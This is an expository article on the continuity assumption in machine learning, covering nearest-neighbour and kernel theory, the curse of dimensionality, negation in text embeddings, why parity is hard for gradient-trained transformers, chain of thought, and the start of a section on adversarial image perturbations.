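# The continuity assumption in machine learning, and wrong answers that resemble right ones

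## Why learning methods expect similar inputs to share a label

In machine learning, the continuity assumption is that inputs close to each other usually have the same label. A label is the answer a program must predict for an input, such as "cat" for a photograph, "spam" for an email, or "correct" for a proof. A program that learns from examples needs an assumption of this kind because its examples cover only a small fraction of the inputs it will later receive, and closeness is the most common basis for generalizing from known cases to new ones. The assumption mostly holds for photographs. For example, a picture of a cat still shows a cat after someone brightens it a little.

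The continuity assumption often fails when the label is correctness. The equation $(x+1)^2 = x^2 + 2x + 1$ is true for every number $x$. Changing one of its fourteen symbols gives $(x+1)^2 = x^2 - 2x + 1$, which is true only when $x$ is 0 and so is wrong as a rule of algebra. A program that has seen the true equation labeled "correct", and that labels new equations by their resemblance to old ones, will label the false one "correct" too. The false equation is a near miss, meaning a wrong object that differs only slightly from a right one.

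### Why examples alone settle nothing

David Hume raised this difficulty in the eighteenth century, when he asked what justifies expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because similar loaves have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. The inference relies on the principle that "instances, of which we have had no experience, must resemble those" we have experienced. We cannot prove this principle by logic, since there is no contradiction in the course of nature changing tomorrow, and we cannot support it from experience either, because any argument from experience already assumes it.

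This argument is related to the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not, which makes eight possible kinds. A learner tastes six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty. Each of those two can be tasty or not, so there are four possible cases. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one. Its average error over the four cases is 1/2, no better than tossing a coin. The same holds for a learner that expects the pattern so far to continue and for one that expects the opposite.

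The average in this result gives every possible labelling equal weight, and the result depends mostly on that choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. A more modest lesson survives their criticism: a procedure that takes in only data must have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others.

Real data favour some biases over others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured how far trained neural networks could compress the labels of real datasets. The labels of standard image collections, and of most of the tables they tried, compressed well, whereas almost no randomly drawn labelling compresses at all. When they reshaped tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images, networks designed for photographs still fitted the correct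 labels more readily than random ones. They argue that neural networks are biased towards simple rules, and that many real problems have simple rules.

Simplicity and continuity are different biases, though. The rule for whether a whole number is even fits on one line, but the answer changes from each number to the next.

### The assumption in exact form

Suppose a function $f$ gives each input its true output. The function meets the Lipschitz condition if there is a number $K$ such that, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

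$$d_Y(f(x), f(x')) \le K \, d_X(x, x').$$

Here $d_X$ is the distance between inputs and $d_Y$ the distance between outputs. $K$ limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. If $K$ is 2, inputs 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.2 apart.

Labels such as "correct" and "incorrect" do not vary gradually. If we write 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, inputs with different labels have outputs exactly 1 apart, so the inequality requires the inputs to be at least $1/K$ apart. If distance means the number of changed symbols, $K = 1$ is enough for the two equations and for every other labelling of strings, because different strings always differ in at least one symbol. A learner therefore benefits from the condition only when $K$ is small enough, given the spacing of its examples, that the label has little room to change between one example and the next.

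In *Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) put the assumption less formally, saying that if two points are close, their outputs should be close too. They note in a footnote that the usual name, "smoothness assumption", is loose, since the condition only concerns continuity. To learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, they need a more specific version, the semi-supervised smoothness assumption, under which close points should have close outputs if they lie in a high-density region. Applied from one point to the next, this implies that two inputs joined by a path of closely packed points probably share a label, even when they are far apart.

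The cluster assumption, the special case for classification, is that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between classes runs through a region where few inputs fall. Chapelle and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits. A shape halfway between a 0 and a 1 would be a very elongated zero, which hardly anyone writes, so unlabelled digits are enough to reveal the gap between the classes. In algebra, though, people who half remember the rule often write $-2x$ where they should write $+2x$. The true equation and its near miss therefore sit together in a well-populated region, and unlabelled equations would not help to separate them.

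The manifold assumption, which concerns only the inputs, holds that data with many coordinates lie roughly on a manifold, a curved surface of far fewer dimensions. A photograph of a face may contain a million pixels, but as the head turns from left to right, the pictures trace a single curve. Distances along the surface then matter more than distances through the empty space around it.

### How nearest neighbours and kernels rely on it

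The nearest-neighbour rule applies the continuity assumption directly by giving a new input the label of the closest known example. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to the *Book of Optics* by the eleventh-century scholar Alhazen, who used it to explain how people recognise objects. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges began the analysis of when and why the rule works in an unpublished technical report in 1951. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, given enough examples, the rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible predictor.

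A short proof in lecture notes by Cesa-Bianchi (2024), *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor*, makes it easy to see where continuity comes in. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input at $x$ has label 1. Labels can be uncertain (two patients with identical test results may not both be ill), so even a perfect predictor errs at $x$ with probability $\min\{\eta(x), 1-\eta(x)\}$. Now suppose the nearest example sat at exactly $x$. Its label and the new input's label would disagree with probability $2\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))$, which is at most twice the perfect predictor's error. In reality the example sits a little way off, at $x'$. If $\eta$ meets the Lipschitz condition with constant $c$, the move from $x$ to $x'$ adds at most $c$ times the distance between them. Cesa-Bianchi then bounds the average distance to the nearest of $m$ examples by cutting the space into small cubes and bounding how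 often a new input lands in a cube with no example in it. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, each between −1 and 1, the result is

$$\text{expected error} \le 2 \times (\text{best possible error}) + 4c\sqrt{d}\; m^{-1/(d+1)}.$$

In algebra every label is certain, so the best possible error is 0 and the bound reduces to the term containing $c$. If a right object and a near miss are a distance $\delta$ apart, $c$ must be at least $1/\delta$. Once the typical distance between a new input and its nearest example exceeds $\delta$, the bound rises above 1 and is uninformative, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

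Kernel methods soften the rule. Instead of copying one neighbour, they add up contributions from all the examples $x_i$, weighted by closeness:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(u,v) = e^{-\|u-v\|^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Training determines $\alpha_i$ and $b$. The function $K$ here is the Gaussian kernel, and its width $\sigma$ sets what counts as near. An example at distance 0 gets weight 1, one at distance $\sigma$ gets 0.37, and one at distance $3\sigma$ gets about 0.0001. Support vector machines, among the leading methods of the early 2000s, work this way.

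### What many dimensions cost

A method that relies on neighbours needs to have neighbours, and in a space of many dimensions nearly everything is far from everything else. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, put numbers on the problem. For a wide class of kernel methods with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the expected error has the form

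$$\frac{C_1}{n\sigma^d} + C_2\,\sigma^4,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. A narrow kernel makes the fraction large, because few examples fall within reach and their average is noisy. A wide kernel makes $C_2\sigma^4$ large, because the average mixes in examples from places where the true answer is different. With the best compromise the error shrinks like $n^{-4/(4+d)}$, which in one dimension is $n^{-4/5}$. Equating the two rates gives the exchange: a problem that needs $n$ examples in one dimension needs about $n^{(4+d)/5}$ in $d$ dimensions.

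| Dimensions | Examples needed to match 100 examples in one dimension |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | about 250 |
| 5 | about 4,000 |
| 10 | about 400,000 |
| 20 | about 4 billion |

These figures are orders of magnitude, but a cleverer method would not avoid them. *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Regression* (Lafferty and Wasserman, 2007) gives the same rate as the best that any method can guarantee over all functions with smooth second derivatives. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 coordinates, the formula gives a number of examples more than 1,200 digits long. Programs learn to sort such pictures from tens of thousands of examples, so continuity over raw pixels can't be the whole explanation.

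The manifold assumption is another part of the explanation. Bengio and colleagues note that if the data lie on a surface of low dimension, only the dimension of the surface matters, because near neighbours on the surface are also near in the surrounding space. Lafferty and Wasserman show that ordinary regression methods adapt to the surface automatically, without unlabelled data. They also find that the usual semi-supervised smoothness assumption is too weak to speed up learning when the data do not lie on such a surface. They therefore propose a stronger assumption that ties the shape of the true function to the density of the data.

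Besides high dimension, frequent changes in a function's answer also increase the number of examples needed to learn it, even along a single line. Bengio and colleagues show that if a Gaussian kernel method must switch its answer $2k$ times along some straight line, it needs at least $k$ examples. A sine wave has a very short description but can switch any number of times, so a learner that relies on continuity alone needs more examples as the number of waves grows. For parity, which flips whenever a single bit changes, they prove that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of bits. They take this as a reason to look for learning methods that are not local.

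### Close in what respect?

The continuity assumption is meaningless without a similarity measure, a rule that defines how close two inputs are. Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of measure can make prediction impossible. We can always define a perfect measure by putting all correct objects at distance 0 from each other and at distance 1 from all incorrect ones. The assumption then holds without exception, but the measure is useless because computing it requires knowing which objects are correct.

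Text has no natural measure of distance. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, compare the sentences "I am happy" and "I am sad". These are effectively identical for a program that identifies sentence structure but opposites for one that detects mood, so no single distance between sentences can serve both tasks. Each question in the benchmark *C-STS* (2023) asks how similar two sentences are in a stated aspect, and the right answer often changes a great deal with the aspect.

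How similar the two equations are also depends on the measure. They are close if we count the symbols that differ, but when $x = 1$, the left side is 4 and the right sides are 4 and 0. A measure that compares the values of the two sides would separate the equations, but making that comparison is already close to checking the algebra. Researchers disagree about whether computer programs are continuous, and the question has no answer in the abstract, partly because the answer depends on the choice of similarity measure.

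### Learned representations

Neural networks largely learn their own measure of similarity instead of relying on one chosen by people. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which it passes to the next layer. The network computes its answer from the final representation. Training adjusts the layers until a simple rule on that representation gives the right labels, which tends to bring inputs with the same label closer together and move others apart. Two photographs of the same cat from different angles may have similar final representations even if they share hardly any pixel values.

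The continuity assumption now applies to the network's representation rather than to the raw inputs. Inputs that are close in the representation must share a label, and whether they do depends on what training has produced as well as on the world. Sun and colleagues formalize this by measuring how much the network's loss (its penalty for error) changes between pairs of inputs, relative to their distance in a hidden layer instead of the distance between the raw inputs.

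A learned representation can group things by the wrong property, and negation is a clean test for this. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) examined embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers for search and comparison. The usual score, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Cao compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that human raters had scored at 0.96 out of 1. One model gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Eight of nine models placed the headline closer to its negation than to its paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally.

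Cao repeated the headline comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs. In about 52 percent of the pairs that humans rated roughly equivalent, a sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner. The same was true of nearly a quarter of the pairs with the highest human ratings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar result for a long sentence about research grants. The original sentence had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with the words "very well" inserted, and 0.98 to a negated version.

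The likely cause is how these models learn. As *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains, they infer what words mean from the words around them, and "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" appear in similar contexts. A model's representation can still contain information about negation, even though the similarity score reflects it poorly. In models that place pictures and captions in a shared representation, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that "not" shifts a caption in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31 percent of the representation's length.

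Cao's repair supports the same conclusion. Using sets of a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation, Cao calculated how much each coordinate helps to tell the paraphrase from the negation, and gave the helpful coordinates more weight. This significantly improved sensitivity to negation without changing the model. Cao keeps the original weights for tasks such as search by topic, where a sentence and its negation belong together. These results concern distances inside nine fairly small models, the largest with 560 million parameters. They do not show whether a large chatbot can recognise a contradiction when asked to.

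### Smooth truth, smooth models and low average error

A model can be smooth when the problem is not, and neither kind of smoothness guarantees that the model is accurate. The true function is smooth if similar inputs share labels, which depends on the problem and the chosen measure of similarity. A model is smooth if it gives similar inputs similar outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. Its average error depends on the model, the true function and which inputs occur.

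Language models are smooth in at least one provable sense. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most such models, provided that the numbers encoding each word's position stay within fixed bounds. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a fraction $\delta$ such that if two prompts have the same length and last token (a word or piece of a word) and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their tokens, the model's probabilities for the next token differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The fraction depends on the model and the tolerance, but not on the prompts' length.

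This rules out some very simple tasks. For example, no single transformer of this kind can keep predicting both a row of zeros and a row in which ones appear at ever wider intervals (1010010001...) correctly forever, with a fixed margin of confidence. The ones become so rare that the fraction of places where the two rows differ falls towards zero. In an experiment, Pasten and colleagues gave several language models 100 copies of a row of 190 zeros, each with one digit changed at random. No model changed its prediction of the next digit.

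Sun and colleagues, on the other hand, cite a proof that transformers are *not* Lipschitz continuous. Both results can be true, because the Lipschitz condition is stricter than continuity, requiring a single constant $K$ to limit how fast the output changes everywhere, and because Pasten and colleagues measure distance by the share of tokens that differ. Their theorem also doesn't give a value of $\delta$ for any actual model. One wrong sign in a fourteen-token equation changes 7 percent of the tokens, which may well exceed $\delta$. In a 20,000-token proof, it changes 0.005 percent, so the theorem is a more plausible concern there.

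A model that gives similar inputs similar labels works well when the correct labels follow the same pattern, but it makes mistakes on near misses, where a small change in the input changes the correct label. Some image classifiers make the opposite error. They change their answer after an alteration too small for a person to see, even though the picture still shows the same thing.

A low average error can hide either fault. Suppose a model trained to judge whether answers are correct is given 500 true equations, 490 nonsensical ones and 10 near misses. If it rejects the nonsense but accepts everything else, it is right 99 percent of the time even though it gets every near miss wrong. Guarantees that hold only on average can hide the same failure. Sun and colleagues designed theirs to disregard atypical inputs, which the Lipschitz condition would cover, and that is sensible for many uses of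 language.

The continuity assumption is less sensible when the atypical inputs are the ones that matter. Chen and Shah's condition for neighbours to predict classes well is that inputs seldom land near the boundary between labels. How often they land there depends on their source. Equations copied from textbooks rarely do, but equations from students who half remember the rule, or from a program trained until a checker accepted its work, may land there most of the time.

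## Parity: changing one bit reverses the answer

The parity function checks whether a string of bits (zeros and ones) contains an even number of ones. The string 101 has two ones, so it is even, while 100 has one and is odd. Changing one bit always reverses the answer, because it adds or removes a one. If we call even strings "correct" and odd strings "incorrect", every string one bit away from a correct one is a near miss.

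Parity breaks the continuity assumption as thoroughly as any function can, and it is simple enough that researchers can prove theorems about how learning methods fail on it. It also matters in ordinary programs. A loop that keeps subtracting 2 from a positive whole number and stops only at 0 will stop if the number is even and run forever if it is odd.

### The three-bit case

There are eight strings of three bits. Sorted by their distance from 000, they alternate between the two labels:

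| Bits changed from 000 | Strings | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | even |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | odd |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | even |
| 3 | 111 | odd |

Suppose a nearest-neighbour rule has every string except 000 as an example. The three closest examples are all odd, so the rule wrongly predicts "odd". The same happens whichever string we leave out, because all three neighbours of any string have the opposite label. Even with seven of the eight strings as examples, the rule always gets the last one wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

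Consulting more neighbours does not help. If all seven examples vote on 000, "odd" wins by four to three. Nor does it help to give closer examples more weight, as a Gaussian kernel does. The squared distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ, so an example $k$ bits away has weight $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ lies between 0 and 1. Counting even examples as positive and odd ones as negative, the vote on 000 is

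$$-3\gamma + 3\gamma^2 - \gamma^3 = (1-\gamma)^3 - 1,$$

which is negative for every possible width. With $d$ bits the vote is $(1-\gamma)^d - 1$, also negative. Trained kernel methods can make the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues note that a support vector machine may get all its training strings right and still learn something like the opposite of parity on new ones, though only for certain sizes of training set.

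### Why a kernel method needs half of all strings

Training can choose a different weight $\alpha_i$ for each example and add a constant $b$, which makes a kernel method more flexible than a fixed vote, but it still needs a very large number of examples. Bengio and colleagues considered a weighted sum $f$ of Gaussians of equal width, each centred on a string of $d$ bits. They proved that if $f$ is positive on every even string and negative on every odd one, at least $2^{d-1}$ of the weights $\alpha_i$ are not zero. For ten bits, that means at least 512 Gaussians. Since each Gaussian is centred on a training example, the training set must include at least half of the 1,024 possible strings before the method can get them all right. For 30 bits, it would need more than 500 million examples.

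The proof starts with a single bit and no constant $b$. The string 0 is even and has weight $\alpha_0$, and the string 1 is odd and has weight $\alpha_1$. Each Gaussian has the value 1 at its own centre and $\gamma$ at the other string, so the correct signs require

$$\alpha_0 + \gamma\alpha_1 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_1 + \gamma\alpha_0 < 0.$$

The second inequality holds only if at least one weight is negative, and the first only if at least one is positive, so the weights have opposite signs. Subtracting the second inequality from the first shows that $\alpha_0$ is the larger weight. Each weight is therefore nonzero and has the sign of its own string's label.

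The argument extends to longer strings by pairing each string that ends in 0 with the one that differs only in its last bit. At every string ending in 0, the partner's Gaussian is $\gamma$ times the original's, so on this half $f$ is a sum of Gaussians over strings of $d-1$ bits, with combined weights $\alpha_0 + \gamma\alpha_1$, and it solves parity there. If the claim about signs holds for $d-1$ bits, each combined weight has the sign of its label. The other half works the same way with the labels reversed. Each pair then satisfies the two inequalities above, or both with their signs reversed, so the claim also holds for $d$ bits. Without $b$, all $2^d$ weights must therefore be non-zero.

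Allowing a constant $b$ halves this number. Every string has the same number of other strings at each distance, so adding $\beta$ to every Gaussian's weight changes $f$ by the same amount on all strings, and some $\beta$ has the same effect as $b$. By the first part of the proof, $\alpha_i + \beta$ must be positive for even strings and negative for odd ones. If an even string and an odd string both had $\alpha_i = 0$, $\beta$ would have to be both positive and negative. So only one kind of string can have zero weights, and all $2^{d-1}$ strings of the other kind need a Gaussian. This bound is tight, because a negative $b$ with a suitable positive weight on every even string solves the problem.

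### A short rule that local methods cannot use

The theorem depends on where the Gaussians are centred. Bengio and colleagues point out that $d+1$ are enough if they can be centred anywhere, which is 11 instead of 512 for ten bits. Parity depends only on the number of ones, which has only $d+1$ possible values. The value of a Gaussian centred on the diagonal line from all zeros to all ones also depends only on the number of ones, and $d+1$ such Gaussians with the right weights can produce any pattern of answers across those values. But to place them there, we must already know that only the number of ones matters, which is most of the solution.

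A short program can compute parity for strings of any length by counting the ones, dividing by 2 and taking the remainder. Bengio and colleagues note that a learner biased toward functions with short descriptions in a programming language such as C would need few examples to learn parity.

This preference for short programs is an alternative to the continuity assumption. It ranks rules by the length of their description, without using similarity between inputs. It needs few examples but a great deal of computation, because the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) reduced this computation in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* by using a pretrained language model to guide the search. On tasks that included variants of parity and testing for prime numbers, their method often found the exact rule from a small set of examples,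 and the rule kept working on much longer inputs. Transformers trained in the usual way could fit the same examples but did not generalize reliably.

Ordinary algebra is another non-local method. It even works on a harder version of the problem, which many researchers study, where the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of the bits. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ is in the subset and 0 if it is not, and write 1 for an odd answer and 0 for an even one. Suppose 110 and 011 both have the answer 1, and 111 has the answer 0. Counting in remainders after division by 2, these examples give

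$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0.$$

The first and third equations give $s_3 = 1$. Then $s_2 = 0$ and $s_1 = 1$, so the hidden subset contains the first and third bits. This method is called Gaussian elimination and is unrelated to Gaussian kernels. For $d$ bits it needs only about $d$ random examples, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*.

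Gaussian elimination needs correct labels, because a few wrong ones make the equations contradict each other. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the best known algorithm for noisy labels takes time $2^{O(d/\log d)}$, which is nearly exponential in the number of bits $d$.

### Measuring sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit changes to that input that change the output. Its average sensitivity for strings of length $n$ is the mean over all $2^n$ strings. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes sensitivity as an analogue of smoothness for discrete inputs. For bit strings, the continuity assumption is that strings one bit apart usually share a label, which is true of functions with low average sensitivity.

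*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) compares parity with two functions that are less sensitive to changing a single bit. One copies the first bit, and the other, majority, outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are ones.

| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, $n$ bits |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1.5 | grows like $\sqrt{n}$ |
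| Parity | 3 | $n$ |

The average sensitivity of majority is 1.5, but sensitivity varies widely between inputs. No single change affects the majority in 000 or 111, but two of the three possible changes affect it in each of the other six strings. Most longer strings are far from a tie and have a sensitivity of zero, while in a nearly tied string, changing any one of about half the bits can reverse the result. A function can therefore satisfy the continuity assumption on average and still have many near misses close to the boundary.

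### Why gradients carry almost no signal

A small neural network can represent parity without placing a Gaussian on each example. Shoshani and Shamir describe one that computes the parity of $k$ bits with a single hidden layer of $k+1$ units. Finding the right weights is difficult. Training normally uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest (given by the gradient).

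In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained a network to compute the parity of a hidden, randomly chosen subset of $d$ bits. The network had a hidden layer of $10d$ units, more than enough to represent any of these functions. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as $d$ grew. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

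They explained this by counting the possible answers. There are $2^d$ subsets and hence $2^d$ parity functions, any two of which agree on exactly half of all inputs and are therefore uncorrelated. The gradient depends on the hidden function only through averages, which measure how well that function correlates with the way the network's output responds to changes in its weights. No fixed response can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions. As a result, the variance of the gradient across the possible hidden functions is at most

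$$\frac{G^2}{2^d},$$

where $G$ limits the size of the network's response. For 30 bits, the denominator is more than a billion. Nearly every hidden subset gives practically the same gradient, so following it provides almost no information about which subset is the right one. A larger or deeper network does not escape this bound.

Even if we know every relevant bit except one, we can still only guess the parity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews work by Emmanuel Abbe and others that identifies this as the key obstacle for gradient methods. Other functions contain simpler correlations that a network can learn first and build on, but parity has none.

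*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 theorem does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, cannot learn parity. In principle, the right algorithm could reconstruct the function from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The theorem also assumes that the subset of bits is random, so it does not cover the parity of all the bits, which is a single known function.

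Shoshani and Shamir addressed the second gap for networks with one hidden layer, trained from random weights by gradient descent with some added noise. They proved that this training fails to learn any fixed parity of $k$ bits if $k is large enough. Unless some quantity such as the number of steps is exponentially large in $k$, the network's score ends up within $e^{-k/18}$ of what it would get by always outputting zero. With ordinary settings, "large enough" means many hundreds of bits, so the theorem does not explain failures at 30 bits.

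### Transformers prefer functions of low sensitivity

A transformer can fail at parity because its architecture cannot represent the function or because training does not find it. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$. Parity's average sensitivity grows like $n$, so one layer is not enough. They also constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity without the unusual components that earlier constructions relied on. When deeper transformers fail at parity, it is therefore because training does not find the solution.

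The preference is present even before training. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers with random weights mostly compute functions of low sensitivity. Even those with 12 layers showed a stronger preference than one-layer recurrent networks, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory. Recurrent networks also learn parity more easily.

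Hahn and Rofin traced the preference to how transformers combine information. A transformer's attention layers take weighted averages over the positions in the input. If the weight is shared among $n$ bits, changing one bit moves the average by only about $1/n$, and the network must amplify this difference to reverse its answer. It can do so through layer normalization, which divides a list of numbers by their spread. When the spread is close to zero, the division greatly magnifies small differences, but a slight change to the network's parameters then alters the spread and undoes the amplification.

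Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length $n$, even tiny random changes to its weights will cause substantial errors on long enough inputs. Weights that compute parity are therefore surrounded by much worse solutions, which Hahn and Rofin call a sharp minimum, and training is unlikely to reach them. In their experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the majority and first-bit functions. When transformers did learn parity on 25 bits, the error fell suddenly, just as sharpness jumped.

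This preference also affects unseen cases. In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin took random functions of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and had them label all the strings. The functions the transformers learned were less sensitive than the true ones, and the gap was larger with fewer examples. The transformers had filled in the missing labels as though similar strings usually shared a label, although nobody had programmed them to.

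In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) strengthened the theory by going beyond average sensitivity. They proved that a transformer with random weights and enough width for its depth almost surely has some inputs of zero sensitivity at every sufficiently large length. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that compute it at all lengths occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. The bias toward low sensitivity persisted after training.

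These theorems concern very long inputs, so they are a poor guide to what transformers can learn at any particular length. Kövér and colleagues' result also rules out the first-bit function, which, like parity, has no inputs of zero sensitivity, yet transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. It is also unclear how well average sensitivity describes large language models. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that it describes them badly, partly because the first and last tokens consistently influence their output the most.

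A preference for low sensitivity can also hurt learning on functions other than parity. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studied transformers trained on inputs in which noise had corrupted some of the bits. The function that best predicts the labels from noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true function, so a transformer may learn it instead. Across 3,200 random functions that each depended on only a few bits, transformers tended to do worse at recovering the true function as this difference in sensitivity grew.

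### Writing out the intermediate results

Parity becomes easy if the model can write down a running answer. Language models do something similar when they produce a chain of thought, a series of written intermediate steps before the final answer. For the string 10110, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the steps are:

| Step | Next bit | Previous result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
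| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last result is 1, so the string is odd. Each result depends on only two bits, so every step has a sensitivity of 2 however long the string is. The whole function is as sensitive as before, but the model doesn't have to compute it in a single step. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded for any process that keeps track of a fixed number of states. When they trained transformers to write out the running parity, sharpness remained low even for strings of about 300 bits.

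Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already found in 2017 that intermediate answers help a network learn parity. Each input was a set of $k$ images of sloping lines, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped one way. One network learned from only this label, while another also learned from the slope of each line. The network with only the parity label learned much more slowly, and for larger $k$ it made no progress in 20,000 training steps, while the other needed at most 2,500.

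Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for transformers. They split the parity of a hidden subset of $k$ bits into a tree of two-bit parities. For eight bits, the model finds the parity of four pairs, combines those results into two, and then combines the two into one. They showed that without the intermediate results, methods that rely on approximate average gradients need an impractical number of steps. When given the correct intermediate results during training, a one-layer transformer learned the task in a single gradient update.

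The counting argument that explains the failure also helps explain this success. For 30 input bits, there are more than a billion possible subsets but only 435 possible pairs, so the gradient for a pair carries a usable signal. However, Kim and Suzuki built the two-bit parity into their model, so it only had to learn which bits to combine.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) gives upper limits on a transformer's error when it computes the parity of all the bits in a string. The limit grows exponentially with the length of the string if the transformer answers in one go, but only linearly if it writes out the steps. These guarantees are for an idealized learner, and a weak guarantee does not prove that a real model will fail.

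In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that the content of written steps was essential, and that the extra computation from longer text did not help on its own. Their task was a harder relative of parity, in which the model combines a sequence of rotations and tracks which of 60 positions results. Small transformers that wrote out each intermediate position were right every time, for sequences of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the 1.7 percent expected from guessing. Models that wrote down only some of the positions also did no better than guessing.

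Training a network on intermediate results can remove much of its need for written steps later. In the same study, small transformers learned to add as many as 128 numbers and give the remainder after division by 60, which is parity with 60 states instead of two. They did this without a written chain, but their training included the correct running total at every position. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) starts with written steps for parity and gradually replaces them with blank padding, so that the network learns to compute the intermediate results internally.

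### One wrong step

Writing out the steps makes parity learnable, but it also makes the final answer sensitive to errors in the steps. Each wrong step reverses everything after it, and a second one reverses it back. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that the final answer is wrong exactly when the number of wrong steps is odd. If each of $m$ steps fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of a wrong answer is

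$$\frac{1 - (1-2\varepsilon)^m}{2}.$$

With 100 steps and a 1 percent error rate per step, the answer is wrong 43 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. Reducing the error rate to 0.1 percent brings this down to 9 percent.

The errors are at least easy to find, because we can check each step from one bit and two written results. He and colleagues conclude more generally that a model grading reasoning in a single pass can check a chain if every step follows by a simple computation from the input and a few earlier steps. If the chain leaves out the hard part and gives only the conclusion, the grader has to solve that part itself.

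## Images and molecules: small physical changes

Hardly any small change to a photograph alters what it shows, unlike parity, where changing any single bit reverses the answer. Networks trained on photographs may still change their answer when the picture shows the same thing, or keep it when a small change has turned the picture into something else. Training against the first mistake can make the second more common.

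### Tiny changes that fool a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the first mistake by searching for it. They took a correctly classified image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network $f$ give that label:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

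The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Since the exact minimum is hard to compute, they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for label $l$, and adjusted the weight until the network gave the wrong label.

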